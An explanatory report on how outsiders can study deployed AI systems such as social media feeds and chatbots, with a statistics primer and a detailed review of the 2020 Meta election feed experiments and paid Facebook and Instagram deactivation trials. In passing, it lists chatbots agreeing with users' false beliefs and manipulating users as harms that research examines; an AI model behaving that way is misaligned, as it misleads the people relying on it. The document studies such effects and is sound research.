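# What independent research access to deployed AI systems can and cannot establish

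## What research access is and how a system's effects are measured

Independent research access is the ability of people outside a company to observe, test or experiment on the company's system and to publish what they find. A deployed AI system is the version people actually use, including its ranking rules, filters, updates and interface, and it is the version the public has most reason to care about. Social media feeds and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are deployed AI systems.

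The company that runs an AI system holds most of the evidence about it. It keeps the logs of who saw what, and it can change the system for some users and not others. An outsider who wants to know whether a feed makes people more hostile, or whether a chatbot makes them lonelier, must either get evidence from the company or collect it without the company's help.

### Feeds and chatbots as deployed systems

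A feed algorithm chooses and orders the posts a social media user sees. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, an explanatory page updated in June 2026, describes four steps. The system first gathers posts shared by the user's friends, groups and followed pages. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500, using signals such as who wrote a post and how the user has interacted with that person's earlier posts. Other models then predict what the user will do with each remaining post, such as scroll past it or open it in full screen. Finally, the system calculates a relevance score for each post and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

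This is AI in the legal sense as well as the everyday one. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding explanation of the EU's AI Act, count recommendations as outputs of AI systems if the software infers how to produce them rather than only following rules that people wrote in advance. Programs that only sort or filter records by fixed criteria fall outside the definition. A chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first without ranking them by predicted interest, looks much more like one of those programs. It is a useful comparison in experiments partly because moving people to it removes the prediction and leaves most of the platform in place.

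The ranking model accounts for only part of what a Facebook user sees. According to Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking*, one AI system orders posts from a user's connections, another orders recommended posts from strangers, and the feed combines both sets of posts with advertisements and other features.

Chatbots are built in a similar way. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, distinguish the model from the product around it. The product can include a hidden system prompt (standing instructions that the company adds to a conversation), routing that may send different requests to different versions of the model, memory of earlier chats, tools such as web search, and filters on the output. Researchers often bypass these layers and send prompts to the model through an application programming interface (API), which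 lets one program call another. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of chatbots in disordered conversations, explains that they do this because the method is cheap, suits large experiments, and keeps out noise from the chat interface. Researchers can imitate some of the product's settings this way, but *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a paper on chatbots' health advice, points out that they cannot reproduce all of them, partly because companies do not document them all.

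Even a perfect copy of the product would leave out its users. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, uses misinformation to explain why this matters. Tests of a model can show how often it produces false statements, but whether anyone is deceived depends on who is using it, in what setting, and whether the product clearly marks its output as synthetic. Damage to public knowledge also depends on factors such as people's sharing habits and the presence of fact-checkers. Some harms may never appear in a single answer. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) traces overreliance and manipulation to patterns of repeated interaction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise states that understanding a system's risk in practice requires studying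 real deployments, including how different users interact with the system and what happens as a result.

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses the term "model testing" for running a fixed set of prompts, "red teaming" for having people try to break the safeguards, and "field testing" for examining what happens when people use an application in realistic settings.

### Four kinds of question

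Researchers can study a deployed system's behaviour, people's exposure to its output, its effects on them, or whether the company's own account of it is true.

| Kind of question | Feed example | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: what does the system do? | Does the ranking favour posts that draw angry replies? | Does the chatbot agree with a user who states a false belief? |
| Exposure: what do people see or read? | How much of what users saw last month was political? | How often do real conversations turn to self-harm, and what replies do those users get? |
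| Effect: what does it cause in them? | Does the ranked feed make users dislike the other party more? | Does daily use make people lonelier than they would otherwise be? |
| Company's account: is it true? | Did the company run the feed during a study as it told the researchers? | Does a safety filter cover all the conversations that the company claims? |

Researchers can have good evidence of how a system behaves and still know almost nothing about what its users see. X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its main feed, which ranks posts using what X calls a "Grok-based transformer model", after the AI model Grok. In January 2026 Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from a German media research institute, noted that the release lacked the training data, the final model and apparently the weightings, so outsiders could not tell why particular posts appeared so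 prominently. In May X added a runnable version with pre-trained model files. But each feed depends on whom the user follows and what they have clicked on, so without that data researchers still cannot use the code to work out what millions of people saw.

Exposure is weak evidence of effect. A user whose feed is full of angry posts may have been angry already, and the ranking may have responded to that. Well-designed field testing can examine both exposure and effect. According to NIST, its possible results include the content that people actually encountered and "whether, how often, and for whom" the interaction did good or harm.

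Questions about a company's account of its system call for verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI developers, distinguishes this from evaluation, which measures or analyses a system's properties. Verification also matters for academic studies, because mistakes in a company's data carry over into research that depends on it. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) notes that production errors left half of the dataset missing in Social Science One, a programme that gave academics Facebook data.

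### Routes to evidence

The most open route is the public interface, which researchers can use as anyone else does, by typing prompts into a chatbot or opening test accounts on a social network. Many use "sock puppets", profiles that a program operates in imitation of a person. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, point out that sock puppets need no cooperation from the platform and let the researcher control the account's behaviour. They add that some systems may detect the puppets and treat them differently, and that most platforms forbid them. The public interface gives black-box access, in which the researcher sees inputs and outputs but no internal workings. This suits questions about the system's behaviour, but sock puppets cannot show how a feed changes people's feelings or opinions.

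Real users can fill part of that gap by donating their data, such as a download of their own Facebook records. They give explicit consent, and researchers can see what these users actually encountered. But people who agree to donate may differ from those who refuse, and some posts may have disappeared from the platform by the time researchers try to collect them.

Companies also supply data, often through research APIs that require an application. The company decides which posts and details researchers can retrieve. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) test whether this data matches what users see by recording what a platform delivers to sock puppets and then looking for the same posts through its research API.

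The most direct way to measure a system's effects is for the company to run an experiment that changes the system for a random set of users. Research that relies on the company to make the change or supply the data is called a company-partnered study. The best-known example is the partnership between Meta and outside academics around the 2020 US election. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) judges that company-run experiments provide the strongest evidence about cause, but they are rare and happen only at the platform's discretion.

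Researchers can also run experiments without the company's cooperation. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to one method, in which volunteers install a browser extension that intercepts posts and reorders them before they appear. The extension works only on the platform's website, so it misses whatever volunteers read in the phone app. Another method is the deactivation experiment, a randomised trial in which researchers pay some users to stop using a platform for a set period. This measures the effect of the whole product but can't show which part caused it.

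Legal demands can require a company to grant some access it could otherwise refuse. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must give qualifying researchers access to public data, and vetted researchers may also obtain some private data. The last route is to work inside the company as an embedded evaluator, with access similar to an employee's. Embedded evaluators can inspect records that are unavailable through any public interface, which makes this route especially relevant to checking the company's claims about itself.

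### How a trial measures an effect

Heavy users of a feed may be more hostile to their political opponents than light users. The feed could have made them hostile, but it is just as possible that hostile people enjoy the feed more, or that a third factor, such as an interest in politics, increases both use and hostility. Comparing the two groups cannot show which explanation is right, however many people the data cover.

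Randomisation can separate a system's effects from other differences between its users. In an invented trial, 2,000 volunteers all use a ranked feed. A random draw moves 1,000 of them, the treatment group, to a chronological feed for six weeks, while the other 1,000, the control group, keep the ranked feed. Because the assignment was random, the groups should be alike on average at the start, even in ways nobody measured. If they differ at the end by more than chance would plausibly produce, the change of feed is the likely cause.

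The outcome in this trial is affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Each volunteer rates both parties from 0 to 100. After six weeks the average gap is 50 points in the control group and 48 in the treatment group, so the estimated effect is −2 points.

Whether 2 points is a large effect depends on how much people's scores vary. The standard deviation (SD) measures this spread. Suppose the SD is 20 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people score within 20 points of the average. The effect is then −2 ÷ 20, or −0.10 SD. Researchers use this unit to compare outcomes measured on different scales, such as a warmth rating and a loneliness questionnaire. An effect of −0.10 SD would move a person from the middle of the control group to about its 46th percentile.

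Another draw of volunteers would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error estimates how much the result would vary from draw to draw:

20 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.89 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which here gives −3.75 to −0.25 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant by the usual convention, but it includes effects close to zero.

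With only 100 people in each group, the same 2-point difference would have an interval of about −7.5 to 3.5. This is a null result, meaning that the trial found no statistically detectable effect. It does not prove that the feed does nothing, because the interval still includes a fall of more than a third of an SD. A null result from a very large trial can be far more informative because its narrow interval rules out all but small effects.

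Testing many outcomes at once is also a problem, because it makes false alarms more likely. Even if the new feed had no effect, a test at the usual 5% level would raise a false alarm one time in twenty. If the 2,000 volunteers answer questions on ten unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each outcome must pass at 0.5%. The polarization result has a p-value of about 2.5%, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by luck in about 2.5% of trials if the feed had no effect. The result would therefore be significant if polarization were the only outcome tested, but it isn't significant after the correction.

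The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Wang and colleagues apply across 63 comparisons, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. Researchers rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare them with a rising series of thresholds, which for ten tests are 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and so on up to 5%. They find the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, then declare that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. If the three smallest p-values in the invented trial were 0.1%, 0.8% and 2.5%, and the rest were above 20%, the first two outcomes would be significant, but polarization, in third place, would still fail because its p-value is above the 1.5% threshold.

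### Whether the result is real, and whether it travels

A study has internal validity if the effect it reports is real in the sample studied. Randomisation protects internal validity at the start of a trial, but later events, such as people dropping out, can undo that protection. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people in the treatment group find the chronological feed dull and stop answering the surveys, and most of those 200 are strong partisans. The remaining 800 would look less polarised than the control group even if the feed had changed nobody's mind. Careful researchers therefore report how many people left each group and whether they differed from those who stayed.

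External validity concerns whether the effect holds outside the study. The 2,000 volunteers may not resemble other users, and six weeks in one country during an election season may not resemble an ordinary year. Chatbot studies raise a similar question of whether results from the API hold for the consumer product, which Wang and colleagues call context validity.

Temporal validity is the degree to which a result still holds after the system and its surroundings have changed. It is a particular problem for research on deployed AI. The trial compares a chronological feed with the ranked feed the company ran during those six weeks, and Meta states that its models and their input signals change frequently. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* notes that chatbot companies make many updates silently. One product name can therefore cover several different systems over time. Brundage and colleagues warn that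 an audit's conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

A trial that changes the feeds of a few scattered people cannot detect effects that appear only when many people's use changes at once. In the invented trial, 1,000 people changed feeds while their friends, and the politicians and newspapers they follow, kept writing posts for an audience with ranked feeds. If the whole network switched, those authors might write differently, and everyone would then read different posts. Economists call this a general equilibrium effect, or more plainly, a community-wide effect. Recruiting more volunteers or running the trial better would not solve this problem.

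## The 2020 experiments that changed Facebook and Instagram feeds

In the autumn of 2020, Meta changed the feeds of tens of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users for the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study. It designed the experiments with 17 outside academics, led by Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. Five of the experiments changed which posts or advertisements people saw. Several of the changes were large, but the researchers detected no change in political attitudes in any of the five.

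### A shared design

Between 31 August and 12 September 2020, Meta placed survey invitations at the top of users' feeds. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, reports that Meta invited 14,643,120 Facebook users, of whom 988,247 clicked, 193,880 consented and 75,276 completed the baseline survey. So about 1.3% of those invited agreed to take part, and about 0.5% completed the baseline survey.

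Participants knew that the study might change what they saw, but not how. The study randomly assigned each of them to a control group or one of several treatment groups. Some of the experiments appear to have shared a control group, since three of the papers report identical figures for the political mix of the control group's feed. Sharing a control group requires fewer recruits, but the results are not fully independent, because an unusual control group would distort every comparison that used it.

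NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned participants in five waves. Two came before the treatment, on 31 August to 12 September and 8 to 23 September (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). In the feed-ranking experiments, the treatment ran from 24 September to 23 December, and the other three waves took place during it, on 9 to 23 October, 4 to 18 November and 9 to 23 December. The election was on 3 November. Nyhan and colleagues took their attitude results from the November and December waves, so people answered between six and thirteen weeks into the treatment.

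The researchers preregistered the experiments, filing their hypotheses and analysis methods before they had the data. This makes it hard to search through dozens of outcomes and report only those that showed an effect. They also corrected for multiple tests and weighted the answers so that the sample resembled the platform's users in traits such as politics, education and activity. Weighting mattered because volunteers were better educated than other users and spent more time on Facebook. It cannot correct for traits that nobody measured, including whatever led one in 75 invited people to accept.

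| Change to the feed | Platforms | Length | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Facebook, Instagram | Three months | July 2023 |
| No reshared posts | Facebook | Three months | July 2023 |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | Facebook | Three months | July 2023 |
| No political advertisements | Facebook, Instagram | Six weeks | March 2026 |
| No posts from repeat sources of falsehoods | Facebook, Instagram | Three months | July 2026 |

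The lead academics had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication, although critics dispute how much independence this gave them.

### Changing what the feed shows

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, and people spent much less time on the platforms. The project summary, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), reports that daily use was 73% above the average US monthly user's in the control group and 37% above it in the chronological group, a fall of about a fifth (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79). Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, mistakenly gives the fall as 73%, which is how far the control group's use exceeded the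 average. Iyer also notes that participants spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so some of them moved from one ranked feed to another.

The content of the feed changed too. On Facebook, the share of uncivil posts fell by 43%, from about 3.2% of what participants saw, while the share from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8%, from about 2.6% to 4.4%. On Instagram, the share of untrustworthy content rose by 22.1% from a lower base, and uncivil content did not fall. Political content increased on both platforms. Untrustworthy content plausibly rose because Meta's ranking had been pushing such sources down, and a feed sorted by time alone did not. Participants also spent less time looking at the feed, so the number of untrustworthy posts each person saw probably rose by less than the share did.

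Guess and colleagues had predicted that the chronological feed would reduce affective polarization and issue polarization (how closely people's opinions line up with their party's), but neither fell significantly. Political knowledge did not change significantly either, although the researchers had expected it to decline.

*Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a companion experiment that removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of Facebook users. Many people blame resharing for making misleading and inflammatory posts go viral. Removing reshares cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, but it also cut political news by more than half. Guess explained in the project's summary that most of the political news in people's Facebook feeds arrives through reshares, and that trustworthy sources are even more common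 among reshares than untrustworthy ones. Participants without reshares knew less about recent news. This drop was clear within the sample but is less certain to hold for all users. Polarization again did not change significantly.

Nyhan and colleagues tested a remedy for echo chambers, in which people mostly see views they already hold. A Meta classifier scored each user's politics from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and the researchers scored Pages and groups by their audiences. For users in the treatment group, Meta moved all posts from like-minded friends, Pages and groups down the feed, political or not. The team chose the strongest demotion that would not leave some people's feeds nearly empty.

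Among the 23,377 participants, like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treatment group saw. On a typical day, that was 143 of 267 posts for the control group and 92 of 255 for the treatment group. Posts from the other political side rose from 20.7% to 27.9% of the feed, but a larger share of the replacement posts came from sources with no clear leaning. The treatment group also saw a little less uncivil content and less from sources Facebook had identified as repeatedly posting misinformation. When like-minded posts did appear, the treatment group was more likely than the control group to comment on or reshare them.

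None of the eight main attitude measures changed significantly. Nyhan and colleagues also looked for effects within subgroups, such as strong partisans and people with little digital literacy, and none of the 272 estimates was significant after correction. A fault in Meta's servers weakened the treatment on 2 and 3 November, the day before the election and election day, but exposure was otherwise stable for three months.

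### Removing political ads and untrustworthy sources

Allcott and colleagues studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. In the main treatment groups, Meta replaced every political ad with a non-political one. For another Facebook group, Meta removed only the political ads that campaigns had targeted with their own data, such as lists of supporters. The team had planned to continue into December, but Meta unexpectedly stopped serving political ads after the election, which cut the experiment to about six weeks.

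Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week, but the median was 9, and the most exposed 1% saw at least 175. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on any of nine main outcomes, which included polarization, knowledge, turnout and opinions of Donald Trump. One possible reason is that presidential ads in the control group mostly reached people who already supported the party that paid for them, and more of the ads asked for donations (46%) than tried to persuade (26%).

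Two results were statistically significant before the correction for multiple tests but not after it. Removing only the targeted ads was associated with more votes for Trump (p = 0.007), and removing all political ads from Facebook was associated with slightly more engagement with political posts. Allcott and colleagues had another reason to attribute the Trump result to chance: removing all political ads had no such effect, even though most presidential ads were targeted.

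*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that removed posts from sources that had repeatedly published falsehoods. Exposure to those sources fell by about 70% on both platforms. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, gives further details in a commentary that UTS republished. Nearly 16,000 users took part, and half of them had the posts removed. The researchers tracked ten outcomes on each platform, including belief in false claims and the ability to tell true claims from false. None changed measurably, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this material, though the estimates for that group were less precise.

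### What Meta's internal data showed about exposure

The partnership also let researchers measure what nearly every adult American on Facebook was seeing, which they could not have done with sock puppets or donated data. Nyhan and colleagues analysed 231 million US users and found that the median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other political side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Only 6.9% of the content the median user saw was political, and 6.7% was news.

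Exposure to untrustworthy sources was much more uneven. According to Rizoiu, the median user got 1.1% of their content from such sources on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. Yet about 53 million Facebook accounts, or 23% of users, received nearly 80% of all this content. Among the most exposed 2.5% (almost six million of Facebook's 231 million users), roughly 60% of the political and social posts that reached them through Pages and groups came from untrustworthy sources.

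An average effect may not reflect what happens to a group like this one. If 2.5% of the 16,000 people in the experiment were equally exposed, there would be about 400 of them, 200 in each half. The standard error for comparing the two halves would be about √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1 SD, so the 95% interval would extend about 0.2 SD either side of the estimate. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow it somewhat, but an experiment large enough to detect small average effects can still miss a moderate effect on the people most at risk.

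Another team in the project, led by Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer, compared the political news people could have seen with what they saw and what they clicked on or shared. Iyer reports that the analysis covered 208 million users, and that liberal and conservative audiences grew further apart at each stage. Far more news links had an almost entirely conservative audience than an almost entirely liberal one. Of the links that fact-checkers had rated false, 97% had more conservative than liberal viewers, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, although such links were a very small share of political news.

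### Reading the null results

Allcott and colleagues supply a useful yardstick for judging how much these null results rule out on affective polarization. By an estimate they cite, it has grown in the United States by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978. Their own intervals rule out effects of the ads larger than 0.043 SD:

0.043 ÷ 0.021 ≈ 2 years

The data therefore still allow for the possibility that six weeks without political ads changed polarization by as much as two years of the national trend. Nyhan and colleagues give a looser bound of 0.12 SD in either direction for their eight attitude measures:

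0.12 ÷ 0.021 ≈ 5.7 years

Both figures are bounds, which mark the largest effect that the data leave reasonably possible. A point estimate is the best single guess of the effect. Seven of Nyhan and colleagues' eight point estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, which is less than a year and a half of the trend. The eighth, for how consistently people's votes and views of candidates followed their ideology, was 0.056 SD, with a range of 0.001 to 0.111 SD. It points towards slightly more partisan behaviour among people who saw fewer like-minded posts, the opposite of what the remedy was meant to achieve.

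The comparison with the national trend is rough, because the trend built up across a whole country over decades and the experiments measured individuals over weeks. Two years of growth in six weeks would be a very large effect, so a bound at that level is good evidence against the strongest claims about political ads. A slower influence could easily go undetected. If each election season's ads added 0.02 SD and the additions lasted, the total would matter after several elections, but an experiment with Allcott and colleagues' precision might well have reported a null result.

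Whether an effect is small enough to ignore also depends on who is using the estimate. Allcott and colleagues estimate that seeing all the Facebook ads instead of none gained a party 0.020 net votes per supporter, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.042. A switch from one candidate to the other counts as two net votes. This is a null result, but the interval includes effects as large as 30 net votes per $1,000 of advertising, and an earlier study of television ads estimated about six. Given that range, a campaign manager could reasonably keep buying ads.

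### Why attitudes may not have moved

Nyhan and colleagues suggest that the changes affected a large share of the feed but only a small share of people's political information. The treatment group in their experiment saw about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day. The project's summary puts political content at 13.5% of participants' Facebook feeds, and if the same share applied to these posts, only about seven of the 51 were political. The change was even smaller in the experiment on untrustworthy sources, which, according to Rizoiu, removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. The control group also saw less of this content than usual for part of the period, because Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election. Such a small change could easily explain the null result in that experiment. It is a weaker explanation for the result of the chronological feed experiment,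 where the new feed cut time on the platform by a fifth and nearly halved uncivil content on Facebook.

People also had television, friends and other websites. If these shape political views much more than Facebook does, changing Facebook alone will do little. The programme's deactivation experiment tested this more directly by paying people to leave a platform for six weeks, and it also found no significant effect on polarization. Evidence from outside the partnership is consistent with this. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Garrett (2026) tracked the online activity of two large panels of Americans. Use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter or YouTube had no statistically significant association with a decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. Garrett did not randomise anyone's use, so this is weaker evidence about cause.

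The presidential election can be at most part of the explanation. Changes of mind may be especially hard to find during one, since most voters have already chosen a side and political messages are everywhere. But *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment on X during the 2024 presidential campaign in which changing how much hostile political content people saw shifted their feelings towards the other party by about two points. That experiment targeted hostile posts specifically, whereas the Meta experiments mostly changed broad categories of content, and this difference may matter more than the election.

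Nyhan and colleagues also note that, for ethical reasons, they only reduced exposure to like-minded sources, and less exposure may not undo what more exposure does. An experiment with nearly 5,000 users of X gives this some support. It suggests that turning on the ranked feed moved opinions in a conservative direction, and according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, the shift persisted after people went back to a chronological feed. If feeds work this way, a study that takes established users off a ranked feed will find little, whatever the feed did to them earlier. The chronological experiment on Facebook offers a partial test, because it increased political and untrustworthy content and still found no change in attitudes. But it also reduced uncivil content, and the two changes may have offset each other.

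None of the five experiments could measure all of the feeds' possible effects. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure effects that had built up over years of use, although people who had joined Facebook earlier did not respond differently from newer users. The experiments also could not detect community-wide effects. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone.

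### What counted as untrustworthy

The findings about misinformation depend on Meta's ability to recognise it. In the experiment by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, a source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it publishing falsehoods twice. Rizoiu notes that these partners published roughly 300 US fact-checks in January 2020. Software then applied the partners' verdicts to matching content, labelling about 180 million items over the year. Any source this process missed counted as trustworthy.

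So the finding that exposure was rare applies to sources Meta had already caught. Meta could have missed a considerable amount. Rizoiu cites an estimate that misleading COVID vaccine content that fact-checkers never flagged had 46 times the total impact of everything they did flag. That ratio may not hold for election content, but no comparable estimate exists for it. Meta probably also missed state-backed influence campaigns, because their operators keep changing accounts and so don't build up a record of violations.

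Labelling whole sources reduces the problem a little. Once a Page had been caught twice, the experiment removed its other posts as well, including falsehoods that nobody had checked. Misleading posts from Pages with a clean record still appeared in both groups' feeds. The experiment is therefore good evidence that removing known offenders for three months had little immediate effect on beliefs, but it provides much less evidence about misinformation in general.

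Repeating the experiment with a better measure would now be difficult. It relied on Meta's third-party fact-checking process to define untrustworthy sources, and Meta ended that process in the United States in April 2025, before the 2020 results appeared in July 2026. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues accept that the intervention they tested "is no longer possible" there. Meta replaced fact-checking with Community Notes, which relies on users to write corrections. The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US vote under the new system, as Mantzarlis (2026) notes in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*.

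## Experiments that paid people to leave Facebook and Instagram

The 2020 feed experiments changed only part of what people saw, whereas a deactivation experiment takes away the whole product. Researchers can run one without the company's help, since any user can deactivate an account and the main requirement is money to pay people to do so. Economists ran a large trial of this kind on Facebook in 2018, and two years later some of them worked with Meta on one more than ten times the size.

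### The 2018 trial

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks, ending just after the November 2018 midterm elections. They recruited participants through Facebook advertisements for a study of "internet browsing". These did not mention leaving Facebook, because that might have attracted an unusual group of people.

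Each participant named the smallest payment they would accept to stay off Facebook for four weeks. A computer then revealed an offer, and anyone whose price was below the offer received the full amount for leaving. This gave participants a reason to be honest, since naming too high a price may mean missing a deal they wanted, and naming too low a price may mean having to leave for less than Facebook is worth to them. Almost every offer was either $102 or nothing, and the computer assigned them at random. So among the 1,661 people whose price was below $102, chance determined which 580 left and which 1,081 stayed.

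The researchers had no access to Facebook's logs. To check whether participants had left, they loaded each person's public profile page, which stops working when the account is inactive. The treatment group's accounts were inactive on 90% of checks.

Participants estimated that leaving Facebook freed an hour a day. They reported spending more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and less time on other online activities. They also spent 15% less time on news, and their news knowledge fell by 0.19 standard deviations (SD). Their well-being improved by 0.09 SD. About 80% of those who left said it was good for them, and several weeks after the trial they were still using the Facebook app 22% less than the control group.

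An index of political polarization fell by 0.16 SD, but the index combined different kinds of measures. The largest change was in how often people saw news that helped them understand their own party's point of view rather than the other party's, which measures exposure more than attitudes. Opinions on policy issues also became less partisan, but affective polarization did not fall significantly.

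### The 2020 design

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the larger trial, which was part of the partnership between Meta and outside academics. Meta asked users whether they would leave for one week for $25, and for six weeks for $150. The final sample contained 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom had been using the platform for more than 15 minutes a day. A random 27% got the six-week offer. The other 73% got the one-week offer and served as the control group, which was larger because each person in it cost less.

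The trial paid both groups to leave for at least a week, so their experiences differed only in the length of the break and the size of the payment. If only the treatment group had had to deactivate, the nuisance might have led more of its members to abandon the surveys. They might also have guessed that the researchers wanted to know how quitting had changed them, and answered accordingly. The drawback is that the trial measures only the effect of the five extra weeks, because any lasting effect of the first week would appear in both groups and cancel out.

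Meta deactivated all participants' accounts on 23 and 24 September. It restored the control group's accounts on 30 September and the treatment group's on 4 November, the day after the election. Participants could use Messenger and WhatsApp throughout.

Meta gave the researchers a daily record of who had logged in. The researchers also matched participants to state voting records and public records of campaign donations, and some participants let them track app use. These measures do not rely on people's memory or honesty, but the survey answers on polarization, knowledge and vote choice do.

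### From being paid to leave to leaving

Some people in the treatment group went back early and gave up their $150. Before the trial, about 90% of participants used the platform on a given day. During the five weeks, the control group returned to roughly that level, while 15 to 20% of the treatment group still logged in each day. Taking the lower figure, the offer reduced daily use by:

(0.90 − 0.15) ÷ 0.90 ≈ 83%

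A simple comparison of the two groups measures the effect of being assigned to leave, which researchers call the intention-to-treat effect. It understates the effect of leaving, because some people assigned to leave did not. Dropping them from the analysis would create a worse problem, because people who cannot stay away from Facebook probably differ from those who can, so the remaining treatment group would no longer resemble the control group.

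Allcott and colleagues instead divide the difference between the groups by the reduction in use. Their regression gives a slightly larger reduction than the rough calculation above. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, a companion paper on the same trial, put it at 87.1% for Facebook and 89.3% for Instagram. For political participation on Facebook, the published effect of leaving implies a difference between the assigned groups of about −0.145 SD:

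−0.145 ÷ 0.871 ≈ −0.167 SD

The division enlarges the standard error by about the same factor as the estimate, so the larger estimate is no more certain. Scaling the estimate also requires assuming that cutting use by half has half the effect of stopping, and that the offer changed people's answers only by changing their use of the platform. The extra $125 could have violated the second assumption by cheering people up, though it is harder to see how it would change their views on immigration. The scaled result applies to people who left because of the $150, and compares not using the platform at all with using it as much as the control group did.

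### Where the freed time went

The effect of leaving Facebook depends partly on what people do instead. In the companion paper, Allcott and colleagues analysed phone-tracking data from about 29% of the Facebook sample and 25% of the Instagram sample. Leaving Facebook cut use of its app by 37 minutes a day, but total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes. About three-quarters of the time freed went to other apps, including Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and web browsers. Leaving Instagram cut use of its app by 20 minutes a day and had no significant effect on total app time.

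This differs from the 2018 trial, in which people reported spending less time on other social media after leaving Facebook. The tracking data deserve more weight because people are poor at estimating their phone use. But people's behavior may also have differed between the two trials, since there was less to do outside the home during the pandemic in autumn 2020.

People who left the platforms did not make up for the political news they lost. In both samples, they reported getting political information about one time fewer per week than the control group, which averaged 26 times a week. They reported getting less of it even from television, perhaps because clips from television channels had been reaching them through Facebook and Instagram.

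### Effects on politics

| Outcome | Effect of leaving Facebook | Effect of leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political participation | −0.167 SD (significant) | −0.090 SD (significant) |
| Political knowledge | −0.033 SD (interval −0.069 to 0.003) | Interval −0.028 to 0.050 SD |
| Affective polarization | −0.031 SD (interval −0.062 to 0.000) | −0.030 SD (interval −0.064 to 0.003) |
| Issue polarization | Interval within about ±0.04 SD | Interval within about ±0.04 SD |
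| Turnout | Interval within about ±1.6 percentage points | Interval within about ±1.6 percentage points |
| Trump's lead over Biden | −2.6 points (interval −4.6 to −0.5) | Interval −1.2 to 3.4 points |

Participation fell mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. Some of this drop is close to automatic, since people who have left Facebook cannot post on it. Turnout did not change detectably in either self-reports or official voting records.

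The small effect on knowledge combines two larger effects in opposite directions. People who left Facebook were worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by 0.098 SD. They were less likely to know, for example, that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan. But they were less likely to believe some false stories then circulating, including one that millions of people had cast fraudulent ballots. Their score for separating true stories from misinformation rose by 0.042 SD, which was not significant after correction (adjusted Q = 0.132). As in Meta's experiment on untrustworthy sources, a story counted as false only if the company's fact-checking partners had judged it false.

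For comparison, college graduates scored more than 0.5 SD higher than other participants on both measures, so neither effect is large. The loss of news knowledge is the more reliable of the two because the 2018 trial also found it, whereas that trial found no detectable change in belief in fake news.

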